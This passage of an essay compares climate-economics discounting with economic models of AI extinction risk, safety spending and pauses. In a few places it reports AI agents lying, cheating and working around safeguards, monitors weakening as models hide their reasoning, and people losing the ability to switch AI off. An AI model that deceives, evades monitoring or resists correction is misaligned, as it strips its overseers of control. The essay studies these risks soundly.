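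A high η was usually a reason to wait in the climate dispute, but Jones treats it as a reason for caution because it gives less weight to the gains from becoming rich. Anyone who uses η = 2 to value an extra unit at 1/190 also has to accept that, on Jones's figures, becoming 14 times as rich raises wellbeing by only about 15 percent, which is too small a gain to justify risking everyone's life.

Jones's second model compares adopting AI permanently with never adopting it. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year. Adoption carries a one-time risk of extinction at the start, and the table shows the highest risk worth taking.

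| η | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption at once | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

With η = 2, even infinite consumption justifies only a 7.1 percent risk of extinction, because wellbeing approaches a ceiling of 7 on a scale where being dead is 0 and life today is 6. With η at 1 or below, there is no ceiling, and infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction, a conclusion Jones finds unappealing.

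Longer lives change the answer because extra years of life do not lose value as people get richer. Jones assumes a death rate of 1 percent a year, which makes life expectancy 100 years, and an effective rate of time preference of 1 percent. At these rates, a steady stream of wellbeing is worth 1 / 0.02, or 50 times its yearly value. If AI halves the death rate, the stream is worth 1 / 0.015, or about 67 times. That gain alone justifies a 25 percent risk of extinction.

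This argument for speed is stronger than the one from consumption, and it gets stronger the more one cares about the future. When Jones cuts the effective rate of time preference to slightly below zero, the acceptable risk rises above 90 percent if AI halves the death rate. But that figure depends on adding up wellbeing across a population that grows because fewer people die. Jones also treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Many people think the chance of extinction is worse, and they would accept less risk.

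Jones made up the yearly risks of 1 and 2 percent to illustrate the trade-off. The bigger limitation is that people in the model cannot make AI safer by spending money or by waiting. Jones considered spending in later work.

In his 2024 essay *Robust Longterm Comparisons*, Ord finds that a simple version of the gamble can be judged without choosing a value for δ, the rate of pure time preference. Suppose AI either kills everyone or multiplies wellbeing at every later date by k. The gamble is worth taking if the chance of survival is above 1/k, because pure time preference shrinks the gain and the loss equally. Stern and Nordhaus could have agreed on this answer without settling their dispute over δ.

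A technology that made life ten times better would then justify a 90 percent chance of extinction, but only if there were no safer way to get it. Ord compares this to paying a million dollars for a bottle of water when dying of thirst. The water may be worth that much, but not if a nearby shop sells bottles for a dollar. Most people who worry about AI want to develop it more slowly and carefully rather than give it up.

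Jones's second model, with η = 2, gives a rough estimate that postponing 10 percent growth by a year loses about 0.2 percent of the value of the future. A year's delay is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about 0.2 percentage points. If AI would also halve the death rate, the delay has to lower that chance by about 0.6 points, since people die while they wait.

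These figures depend on the discount rate, and not every calculation favours delay. The forum post considers a six-month pause that cuts the yearly extinction risk from 1 percent to 0.95 or 0.9 percent. In most of its cases, the lost growth outweighed the added safety. The pause helped only when η was low and either the discount rate was also low or the cut in risk was the larger one. The author also tried to find the best length for a pause, but reported in August 2025 that a coding error had hidden some cases in which pausing was best.

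### Whether growth shortens the dangerous period

Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024) that people who care about survival should often want faster growth. They study existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare.

The argument starts with risks that come from having a technology. Suppose a certain level of technology carries a 0.1 percent risk of catastrophe each year until people move beyond it. If they spend 50 years at that level, the total risk is about 5 percent, but if they pass through it in 25 years, it is about 2.5 percent. Stopping there would be worst, because a constant yearly risk makes catastrophe certain in the end.

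Speeding up helps only if the world eventually becomes safe. If the yearly risk never falls towards zero, catastrophe comes sooner or later at any speed. The philosopher David Thorstad has complained that people mostly assert, without a strong defence, that the present danger is temporary. Trammell and Aschenbrenner offer an economic reason to expect it:

yearly risk = k × A^α × x^β

Here A is the level of technology, which also sets how much people could consume, and x is the share of that amount they do consume. They give up the rest to make the world safer. The constant k sets the overall level of risk, α sets how fast risk rises with technology, and β sets how much giving up consumption reduces risk.

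While people in this model are poor, they spend everything on consumption, so risk rises with technology. As they get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they start to pay for safety. The yearly risk rises and then falls, like pollution in some countries as they develop. The risk falls fast enough for humanity to have a chance of surviving indefinitely only if η is above 1.

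In the main illustration, η is 1.5 and technology grows by 2 percent a year. The risk is 0.1 percent a year today and starts to fall in about 25 years. Humanity has about a 65 percent chance of long-term survival, and jumping ten years ahead would add about 0.7 percentage points to that chance.

The gain is small, but explosive growth could make a much larger difference. Under their formula, if technology grows by 2 percent a year, the yearly risk falls in the long run by about 0.4 percent a year and takes about 170 years to halve. If technology grew by 30 percent a year, the risk would halve in about 12 years.

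This result holds only if β is greater than α. People can then lower the risk by holding their consumption steady and spending all further growth on safety. If α is at least as large as β, people cannot make the world safe, however rich they become, unless their consumption falls towards zero. The model therefore assumes premise 4, that people can still buy protection once they are rich.

It also assumes that safeguards work as soon as people pay for them. Suppose instead that a safeguard takes ten years to develop, however much people spend, and then removes the danger completely. The risk of catastrophe starts at 0.1 percent a year and rises in proportion to technology. Over the ten years, the chance of catastrophe is about 1.1 percent with 2 percent growth and 4.8 percent with 30 percent growth. But if fast growth also cut the development time to one year, the chance would be about 0.1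 percent.

Whether acceleration helps therefore depends largely on whether it speeds up safety work as much as it speeds up the danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which protection improves only as time passes. In that case, faster technological growth can reduce the chance of long-term survival to zero.

Speed may also be dangerous in itself if the risk comes from developing new technology rather than from having it. Building the same AI systems in half the time halves the period of danger, but rushing may more than double the yearly risk. If it does, total risk rises unless people respond by spending more on safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that this response can make acceleration safe in more cases, partly because they assume that one safety measure can cover several experiments, as monitoring sewage for new diseases does. Protective equipment doesn't fit this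 assumption because every laboratory has to buy its own.

Their planner also chooses the best policy for society as a whole, whereas real companies and governments compete. In a 2019 forum discussion of an early draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one commenter objected that fear of falling behind or being conquered can drive countries to build dangerous technology however rich they are. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence. In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings the technology sooner but can raise or lower the risk of disaster.

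Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad enough policy could overturn their result, and they do not oppose regulating risky technologies. In the 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, they conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is usually positive and may be high. This is a good reason not to treat stagnation as safe, but it does not show whether 30 percent growth would be above or below the safest rate.

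### Slower adoption when harm is hard to undo

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024, first circulated in 2023), Acemoglu and Lensman ask how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that may cause lasting harm. In their model, each sector can keep an old technology that improves by 2 percent a year or switch to a new one that improves faster. They set the chance that the new technology will eventually cause a disaster at 20 percent, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, because the model also covers smaller harms.

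If the disaster is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average. Half of the sectors using the new technology at that point cannot switch back. Those sectors suffer damage worth one to five times their output, and the damage grows as the technology improves.

Waiting has option value here, as it did with the mine, because people learn from each year without a disaster. After 20 such years, the chance that one is still to come has fallen from 20 percent to about 8 percent, and after 40 years to about 3 percent. The best plan is therefore to start with the sectors where a disaster would do the least harm and add others as confidence grows.

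When the new technology improves faster, the best plan is to adopt it more slowly. If it improves by 2.6 percent a year, full adoption takes about 40 years, and at 3.8 percent it takes almost 60. The damage the technology does when it goes wrong grows at the same rate as the technology itself. A short delay also sacrifices relatively little when most of the benefit lies far in the future.

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that an extra unit of consumption is worth the same to everyone, so η is zero and there is no growth discounting. To show how much this matters, the table gives the present value of a small permanent loss that grows with the technology, in multiples of the first year's loss. It uses their time preference of 4 percent and assumes that consumption grows at the same rate as the technology.

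| η | Technology improves by 2.6% a year | Technology improves by 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (Acemoglu and Lensman) | 71 | 500 |
| 1 | 25 | 25 |
| 2 | 15 | 13 |

With η = 0, the faster technology makes the loss seven times as large. With η = 1 the difference disappears, and with η = 2 it reverses. Accepting growth discounting therefore removes one of the main reasons for adopting a faster-growing technology more slowly. But the table covers only small losses. Damage worth several times a sector's output could make people poor if it spread widely, and a high η would then be a reason for more caution.

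The model cannot accommodate explosive growth, because the value of the future becomes infinite unless the new technology grows more slowly than the rate of time preference, δ. Growth of 30 percent a year would therefore require a δ above 30 percent. The effect of faster growth also reverses when the possible damage is smaller than the new technology's output, though gradual adoption is still best. The model also assumes that people learn about the danger just as quickly whether or not they use the technology. If they can learn only by using it, they learn less when they hold back.

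The argument for gradual adoption is more secure than the figures of 40 or 60 years. Private companies will usually move too fast because they bear only part of the damage from a disaster. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing the use of the new technology, or temporarily banning it in the sectors where it could do the most harm.

### Which premises the models keep

The table applies the four premises to the worst loss in each model: extinction in Jones, existential catastrophe in Trammell and Aschenbrenner, and, in Acemoglu and Lensman, lasting damage to sectors that cannot switch back.

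| Premise | Jones | Trammell and Aschenbrenner | Acemoglu and Lensman |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Descendants will be richer | Kept, if they survive | Kept, if they survive | Kept, unless the disaster is large enough to make them poor |
| 2. Extra consumption is worth less to richer people | Kept | Kept; long-term survival requires η above 1 | Dropped |
| 3. Lost consumption is a fair measure of the loss | Dropped | Dropped | Kept |
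| 4. People can still prevent or repair the loss once they are rich | Dropped | Kept | Dropped for sectors that cannot switch back |

Jones agrees with Trammell and Aschenbrenner that people become more willing to protect their lives as they get richer. Their advice differs mainly because of premise 4. In Jones's model, society cannot buy safety, so with η at 2 or more it should refuse most large gambles unless AI also lengthens lives. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, people can buy safety at any time, so becoming rich sooner can save them. Acemoglu and Lensman don't treat survival as special. They reach a cautious conclusion because some of the harm is permanent and people can learn about it before they commit themselves.

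## Where the climate precedent holds for AI

Weitzman and Nordhaus both mentioned runaway machines while arguing about the climate, more than a decade before Jones modelled the risks of AI. In his 2009 paper on the dismal theorem, Weitzman listed about half a dozen dangers whose worst outcomes might compare with those of climate change, including pandemics, asteroids and "runaway computer systems". Nordhaus mentioned "robotic enslavement" alongside asteroids in his 2010 draft, and his 2011 article cites Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, which predicts that machine intelligence will far surpass human intelligence.

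These were passing remarks, and neither man analysed AI. But Weitzman did explain why he worried less about two of the other dangers, genetically modified crops and asteroids. Natural selection has tested mutated genes for millions of years, so modified crops are unlikely to overrun wild plants. Astronomers can track asteroids and estimate how often large ones hit the Earth. Nobody has similar experience of a planet receiving so much carbon dioxide so quickly. There is also no experience of machines more capable than people, so by this test AI is closer to climate change than to asteroids. Weitzman acknowledged that his ranking might be little more than "raw intuition".

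More recent writers compare the two risks directly. Four likenesses matter for the argument from richer descendants, and each has a weak point.

### Wealth and danger from the same activity

A society that expects an asteroid in 200 years can sensibly grow first, since growth improves its rockets without changing the danger. Climate change is different because burning fossil fuels produced much of the modern world's wealth and most of the warming. A planner cannot take the wealth of 2100 as given and ask how much safety it will buy, because a different energy policy would change both.

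*Global Warming and Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter in a Cambridge University Press book, calls both developments "endogenous", meaning that they arise from what people do. Anyone who puts 30 percent growth into the Ramsey rule because of AI has also assumed that the AI systems people worry about exist.

Nordhaus found the climate version of this link reassuring, because a hotter world would also have more output to offset the harm. In his 2009 reply, Weitzman objected that this conclusion depended partly on DICE's assumption about how easily extra goods make up for heat. The same objection applies to AI, since extra output could compensate workers who lose their jobs, but not people an AI system kills.

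It may be possible to break the link between growth and danger, however. A solar panel makes the same electricity as a coal plant without emitting carbon dioxide as it runs. If narrow AI systems, such as ones that only design drugs, could supply most of the growth, people could have the wealth without building the dangerous systems. Nobody knows whether narrow systems could supply that much. Carbon dioxide is an unwanted by-product, whereas an AI that can run a company without supervision is valuable for some of the same abilities that would make it hard to stop.

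AI's potential benefits also make restraint harder to defend than it is for fossil fuels. Clean energy can now replace much of what fossil fuels do, but there is no such substitute for the most ambitious benefits promised from AI. In *Notes from the other existential risk*, a 2026 essay, a climate campaigner remarks that nobody claimed fossil fuels would cure cancer. That understates the benefits of fossil fuels, which powered the growth that paid for modern hospitals.

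### A threshold nobody can locate

Nobody knows exactly where the tipping point for Greenland's ice sheet lies, and the ice sheet could pass it centuries before the worst of the flooding. In *Is AI safety the new climate change?*, Dahlgren compares such a tipping point to the "technological singularity", the point at which AI systems begin to improve themselves and progress accelerates rapidly.

AI self-improvement matches only part of the definition of a tipping point. It may be a self-reinforcing feedback, but it is not permanent as long as people can still stop it. A closer counterpart would be the point where people can no longer correct AI systems or switch them off. People might pass that point without noticing any harm. For example, a government could hand control of its power grid and payment systems to AI that works well for years, and discover only when it tries to take back control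 that it cannot.

*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) supports the comparison on more general grounds. It finds that AI systems increasingly show feedback loops, cascading effects and a small chance of extreme outcomes, and recommends that policymakers borrow from climate policy and public health. These features make abrupt change possible, though a system can have all of them without having a point of no return.

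If there is such a point, the absence of visible harm is weak reassurance. Suppose people will lose control with one of the next ten generations of AI, each equally likely, and the harm will appear two generations later. After five generations without harm, they can rule out the first three. They have already lost control in two of the seven remaining cases, a 29 percent chance. In Lemoine and Traeger's climate model the chance would be zero, because people know at once when they have crossed a threshold.

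The calculation assumes that a threshold exists, and *Notes from the other existential risk* warns AI safety advocates against taking this for granted. Climate campaigners had made the mistake that worried Kopp and colleagues, turning the 1.5°C target into "a cliff that wasn't there". When 2024 became the first full year above it, they had to explain that they had not lost. The paper identifies the same mistake in arguments about when artificial general intelligence will arrive. It suggests that probably no single point separates safe AI from dangerous AI, and favors preparations that help in several scenarios.

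This is a good reason to distrust anyone who names an exact deadline. But scientists can look for climate thresholds in evidence of past climates, while there is no record of a society losing control of AI.

### Losing the people who would have paid

In the strong form of the sequencing objection, the disaster also destroys the wealth that was supposed to pay for protection. Weitzman noted in 2011 that nobody can hedge against such a loss by "shorting" the planet (betting that its value will fall). The hedge would fail because nobody would be left to pay out on the bet if civilisation ended.

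Climate change fits this description imperfectly. Weitzman cited research finding that after 11 to 12°C of warming, more than half of today's population would live in places where, at least once a year, about six hours of heat could kill them. Yet he did not think even 10°C would necessarily end the human species. Nordhaus found it hard to see how economic damage from the climate could rival that of the Second World War. He compared 25 of the largest natural disasters between 1950 and 2007 with the worst economic collapses of the period. The two coincided only in Iran, where he thought the revolution had probably caused the collapse.

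AI fits the claim better, if the worst fears about it are right. Extinction would leave nobody to pay for safety, but "robotic enslavement" suggests another way for premise 1, that descendants will be richer, to fail. After a climate collapse, output would be low. If people lost control of AI, world output might keep growing by 30 percent a year and forecasts of it would look excellent, but descendants would still be poor because they would have no say in how to use it.

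Weitzman gave an example in 2009 of how much people might pay to prevent a life-ending catastrophe, and nothing in the arithmetic is specific to the climate. With η = 2 and no discounting, it works out at roughly

share of consumption worth giving up = 1 − 1/(1 + pV),

where p is the probability of the catastrophe and V is what avoiding it is worth, in years of consumption per person. With p at 0.5 percent and V at 1,000 years, people should be willing to give up 83 percent of their consumption to remove the risk. If V is only 100 years, the share falls to 33 percent, and if p is also ten times smaller, it falls to about 5 percent.

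Nobody has measured p or V for AI, so people can use this formula to justify almost any budget. The climate comparison also applies only to the very worst outcomes. If AI caused a cyberattack that closed the banks for a month, the growth argument would hold well, because the survivors would still be rich and could pay for repairs and better defences.

### Profits for a few and risks for everyone

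AI risk is partly an externality, like greenhouse gas emissions. Developers keep much of the profit if a risky system works, but most of the victims will be other people if it goes badly wrong. A bankrupt company cannot compensate them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) identifies the same conflict between immediate economic interests and collective safety in AI and climate change.

Suppose a safeguard costs a company £2 billion and prevents an expected loss of £20 billion, of which £1 billion would fall on the company itself. The safeguard is worth ten times its cost, but the company would be £1 billion worse off for buying it. This is true even if the company does not discount the future, so adopting Stern's values would not change its decision. Growth would not help either. If it made all three sums ten times larger, the safeguard would cost the company £20 billion and save it only £10 billion.

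Waiting for a richer market to buy safety therefore fails at any discount rate. Waiting might still work if a richer government eventually taxes the risk or makes the safeguard compulsory, and can do so before it is too late.

Governments solved a similar problem with the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. *The AI Risk Spectrum* attributes the treaty's success to clear scientific consensus, alternative technologies and financial help for developing countries. There is no such consensus about AI, and alternatives are harder to find. A refrigerator can run on a different coolant, but a company that gives up its most capable AI may have nothing else that does the same work.

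The comparison may exaggerate how much AI companies escape the harm they cause. A driver bears a negligible share of the harm from one car's emissions, but the head of an AI company would die in an extinction like everyone else, and even a minor failure could drive customers away. There are also far fewer people to persuade or regulate. *Notes from the other existential risk* contrasts billions of emitters with a handful of leading AI companies and a dozen or two states that matter.

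This is an advantage for AI policy, but it does not remove the conflict of interest. Fear of death gives executives a reason to protect their own lives, but not everyone else's, and even that reason weakens if a rival will build the same system anyway. The number of developers may also grow. Researchers at GovAI, an organisation that studies AI policy, are quoted in the essay arguing that this will make it less feasible to control which systems get built. They want societies to prepare to absorb some of the harm as well.

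### Measured physics and contested argument

Many critics of the comparison object that scientists have measured the climate danger, while the case for AI catastrophe is mostly argument. Climate forecasts come with models people can test against data. Tyler Cowen complained on the podcast *EconTalk* in 2023 that about twenty years of serious discussion had not produced a mathematical model of how AI would end the world.

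Economists have since modelled what to do about AI risk, but their models only partly answer Cowen. Jones assumes a yearly chance of extinction, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume a formula for it. Neither model includes a testable explanation of how the catastrophe would happen. According to a Cato Institute podcast, Cowen and hundreds of others have since signed a statement that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years, which people can accept without expecting extinction.

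Physical records can put an upper limit on estimates of warming, but no comparable record can do this for the danger from AI. Nordhaus used an Antarctic ice core covering 400,000 years in which temperature and carbon dioxide rose and fell together. Warming itself releases carbon dioxide, so the correlation overstates how much carbon dioxide warms the planet and can serve as an upper limit. He proposed ruling out more than about 12°C of warming from a doubling of greenhouse gases, well below the 20°C to which Weitzman had given a 1 percent chance.

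Some parallels between climate change and AI are better supported than others. A company that keeps the profits and passes the risks on to others has too little reason to buy safety, whether the risk is extinction or a banking failure. But the arguments that AI has a hidden threshold, or could cause a disaster that leaves nobody to pay, depend on claims about future AI that nobody has been able to test.

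Some writers reject fears about both climate and AI. *The Same Prophets Who Sold You Climate Doom*, an opinion piece, calls AI alarm unfalsifiable. It argues that if employers hire less because they expect AI to replace workers, alarmists will cite the drop as proof they were right. This is a fair warning about job forecasts, but it fits climate science poorly because people can compare predicted temperatures with measured ones.

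A 2026 post on the AI blog Planned Obsolescence makes a more careful case for taking AI risk seriously. The author thinks the evidence for this risk will almost certainly never be as strong as the evidence that greenhouse gases cause warming, and sympathises with critics who consider estimates of extinction risk too unreliable to guide policy. But the author notes that Svante Arrhenius's 1896 estimate of warming from carbon dioxide was also speculative, and came about eighty years before anything like a scientific consensus. The author also points to thousands of public examples of AI agents lying, cheating and working around safeguards.

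Those examples are evidence of bad behaviour, but not yet evidence that people can't stop it. Arrhenius's prediction is a weaker precedent than it seems, because people remember the speculative warnings that came true and forget most of the others.

Climate evidence is also much weaker at the extremes, where the strong form of the sequencing objection applies. Weitzman wrote that his own probabilities for 10 and 20°C of warming were "most definitely not based on hard science". In his reply to Nordhaus, he compared the problem to the Cuban missile crisis. Nobody could know the probability of nuclear war in 1962, yet he thought people were right to worry about it.

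Weitzman also suggested that a policymaker who gives even odds to an alarming model and a reassuring one should lean towards the alarming one. Similarly, a homeowner whose equally credible advisers disagree about whether fire insurance is necessary should lean towards buying it, because wrongly going without it would be worse than buying it unnecessarily. In AI, people often dispute whether the alarming view deserves anything like even odds, and Weitzman's advice does not settle that.

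## Where AI's speed and abruptness break the comparison

Climate change unfolds over decades and centuries, while many people who worry about AI focus on the next five or ten years. The shorter horizon changes almost every part of the argument from richer descendants, strengthening some parts and weakening others.

### Five years instead of a century

A loss a century away is worth about a hundred times as much today at Stern's discount rate of 1.4 percent as at Weitzman's 6 percent. For a loss five years away, the difference is only about a quarter, since £100 is worth £93 today at the lower rate and £75 at the higher one. Over a period that short, Stern and Nordhaus could have agreed on roughly the same budget for AI safety, unless they disagreed about how likely the danger was or how much spending would reduce it.

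Discounting for growth matters again if growth becomes very fast. At 30 percent growth a year, people would be 3.7 times as rich after five years, and with η = 2 an extra unit of consumption would be worth about 1/14 as much to them as to people today. As Ord argued, this discount applies to their money but not to their lives.

Most of the people AI puts in danger are alive today. The climate dispute was about what people today owe to richer descendants, but with AI, the people who pay for the safeguards are largely the people who would die without them. They can think safety is worth buying even if they don't care about distant descendants.

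### How much Jones would spend

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, works out what such people should pay if they care only about their own lives. AI brings a single risk of extinction at the end of the next ten years, and people can give up part of GDP each year to lower it. In the main case the risk is 1 percent and no amount of money can remove more than half of it:

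risk = 0.5% + 0.5% × (½)^G

G is total spending over the decade, measured in years of GDP. Spending one year's GDP lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent.

American government agencies value a life at about $10 million, or about 180 years of average consumption. With η = 2, Jones finds that people should spend 15.8 percent of GDP a year to reduce the risk, leaving a risk of 0.67 percent. The share is 16.9 percent if the danger is five years away and 10.2 percent if it is twenty years away. If people also care about one future generation as large as the present one, the share rises to 29.5 percent. Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, including risks between 0 and 2 percent. The average share was 8.1 percent, though in a third of the simulations the best amount was zero. For comparison, the United States lost nearly 4 percent of GDP in limiting Covid-19,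 which had a death rate of around 0.3 percent.

These shares look too high for such small risks. GDP per person in the United States is about $85,000, so 15.8 percent of it for ten years comes to $134,000. In return, each person's chance of dying falls by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The model appears to compare the benefits of ten years' spending with the cost of only one. The table shows the results of Jones's formula at several levels of risk, then the results with all ten years' costs included.

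| Risk of extinction without spending | Share of GDP a year, Jones's formula | Share of GDP a year, counting ten years' costs |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15.8% | 0% |
| 2% | 23.2% | 0% |
| 5% | 32.6% | 8.3% |
| 10% | 39.5% | 15.8% |

A 1 percent risk therefore justifies no spending in the main case, but a risk of 5 or 10 percent still justifies a great deal. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median answer was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question's wording.

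The result also depends on how much risk the spending would remove, which nobody knows. Jones assumes that spending a whole year's GDP would remove only half of the removable risk. If 1 percent of a year's GDP could remove that half, even a 1 percent risk would justify spending about 0.5 percent of GDP a year.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, study an effect that also appeared in Stern's model: a higher chance of extinction gives people less reason to invest in the future, even in preventing extinction. Suppose the risk is the same every year and there is no other discounting. At 1 percent a year, humanity can expect to last 100 years, and lowering the risk by 0.1 percentage points adds 11 years. At 10 percent a year, it can expect to last 10 years, and the same reduction adds about five weeks. The effect depends on the danger recurring every year. If people face it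 once and are then safe, as in Jones's model, a greater danger justifies more spending.

### When the danger comes before the wealth

Economic growth that comes too late to save Greenland's ice sheet can still pay for sea walls, because the worst damage comes long after the loss of the ice becomes irreversible. With AI, the danger could arrive before the new wealth or just as it begins to appear, because the same systems may produce both.

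The table applies the timing condition to two invented scenarios. In both, people wait until they are 50 percent richer than in 2026 and have clear evidence of danger before they start paying for a safeguard.

| | Slow scenario | Fast scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Growth per person | 5% a year from 2027 | 2% a year until 2030, then 30% |
| People are 50% richer | 2035 | 2031 |
| Clear warning | 2036 | 2029 |
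| Lead time | 8 years | 3 years |
| Safeguard ready | 2044 | 2034 |
| Closing date | 2050 | 2030 |

In the slow scenario, people can wait until they are richer and still finish the safeguard six years early. In the fast scenario, waiting makes the safeguard four years late, even though people get rich sooner and the work takes less than half as long. Even a safeguard that worked instantly would be a year late, because people are not rich enough until 2031. If they started when the warning came in 2029, before they were rich enough, they would finish in 2032, still two years late. To finish in time, they would have to start in 2027, when they are hardly richer than today and have no clear evidence.

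Most of this follows from the closing date. In the fast scenario, people lose control of the systems that start the boom. If those early systems are safe and the dangerous ones arrive only in 2036, the safeguard is ready two years early. A fast boom therefore defeats the growth argument if the first systems capable of causing it are already dangerous, but not by itself.

### How much warning people would get

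Scientists can watch an ice sheet shrink for decades, and even after it passes its threshold there may be decades left to save it by cooling the climate. AI is changing much faster, and the pace is increasing. The best outside evidence of this acceleration is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks.

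According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were nearer 1.3 or 3 times, and its estimate is only 1.4 when it includes other developers' models. METR guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, though AI cannot yet make the most important contributions without people. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement.

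Faster AI progress shortens the time between a warning and the danger. Suppose a worrying ability appears two years before a dangerous one at the old pace. People would have about 18 months to respond at 1.3 times that pace, a year at twice the pace, and eight months at three times the pace. A safeguard that takes a year to build would be comfortably in time at 1.3 times the old pace but four months late at three times.

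People may also disagree about whether the warning has come. Anthropic had set an early-warning threshold for risks from AI that automates AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by then. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who read the evidence as showing that the company had crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". People can disagree even about a threshold that a company wrote down in advance, so they should not count on a clear signal.

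An ice sheet does not become harder for satellites to measure as it approaches its threshold, but AI systems may become harder to monitor as they become more capable. Developers often use one AI system to monitor another's actions and written reasoning so that they can step in before it does harm. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested how well this works on the most advanced models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties this monitoring depends on are weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated. One reason is that models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

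In one respect, though, AI is easier to study than the climate, because researchers can experiment on it. They can run thousands of copies of a model in simulated settings and give it many chances to misbehave, while climate scientists have only one planet and cannot tip the Greenland ice sheet as a test. Such experiments could reveal a danger well before it appears in the world, provided that models behave the same way in tests as they do outside them.

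### Whether AI can make up the lost time

The world could already afford 1 percent of GDP for AI safety, so waiting for more money may gain little. A better argument for waiting is that AI will shorten the lead time. If AI can soon do ten years of safety research in one, much of the research funded today will look slow and expensive. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, expects AI to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or misuse. As Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei has an obvious interest in this being true, but METR's findings suggest that AI already speeds up AI research.

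For AI to make a late safeguard arrive in time, it has to speed up safety research more than it speeds up the danger. Suppose a safeguard needs six years of work at today's pace and the danger is four years away. If AI doubles the speed of both, the safeguard needs three years and the danger is two years away, so the safeguard is still late. To arrive in time, safety research has to speed up at least one and a half times as much as the danger does.

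Some safety work may hardly speed up at all. Suppose a safeguard takes three years of research, then another year to pass a law and train inspectors, and the danger is five years away. At today's pace the safeguard is ready a year early. If all research goes ten times faster, including the research that leads to the danger, the danger is six months away. The research for the safeguard then takes less than four months, but the law and the training still take a year, so the safeguard is almost ten months late.

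People also have to check the safety research that AI does for them, which will be harder if they can no longer follow the AI's reasoning. They need some methods for judging its work before they can rely on it. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, doubts that companies are only a year or two from knowing how to make superintelligent AI safe, even allowing for their plans to use AI on the problem. Lifland thinks many years of slowdown are necessary.

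The reply is still persuasive for work that AI is likely to do well, such as writing code and running routine experiments. A sensible funder might save part of its budget for that work and spend the rest now on laws, trained staff and ways of checking AI's work.

Companies could also slow the growth of the danger without slowing safety research. Amodei proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days in which a company may not use a much more capable new model to make later models more capable. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model and finds that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months. The delay is short because companies would keep using their previous model, which is only slightly worse.

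### What a delay would cost

Stern expected emissions cuts to cost about 1 percent of output, and Weitzman suspected at least twice that. Delaying explosive growth would cost far more. If 30 percent annual growth starts a year late, and the economy grows 2 percent in the meantime, people at any later point in the boom will be about 22 percent poorer than they would have been.

Growth discounting gives this loss much less weight because it falls on people who are already rich. With η = 2, losing 22 percent of income reduces the wellbeing of someone 14 times as rich as people today by about as much as a 2 percent loss would reduce ours.

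Longer lives are a stronger reason not to delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. He believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, so some people who die during a delay would otherwise have lived.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom takes this argument furthest in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which counts mainly the interests of people now alive. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. If AI could keep people as healthy as 20-year-olds, they might live for about 1,400 years instead of another 40. The reasoning in Ord's simple gamble would then justify a 97 percent risk of death.

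In many of Bostrom's cases, the best plan is to develop AI quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully. A pause at that stage lets researchers study the actual system instead of guessing what it will be like. But people would have to race towards a threshold nobody can locate and trust themselves to stop just short of it. Bostrom's calculation also leaves out people not yet born, who would lose little from a short delay but would never live if humanity went extinct.

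A recent delay suggests that a developer can give up very little by waiting. In November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the first and largest stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. No incident had prompted the decision, but the company wanted to improve its security and the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as intended). Because other research continued, Lifland estimates that the pause delayed dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks that estimate is slightly too low.

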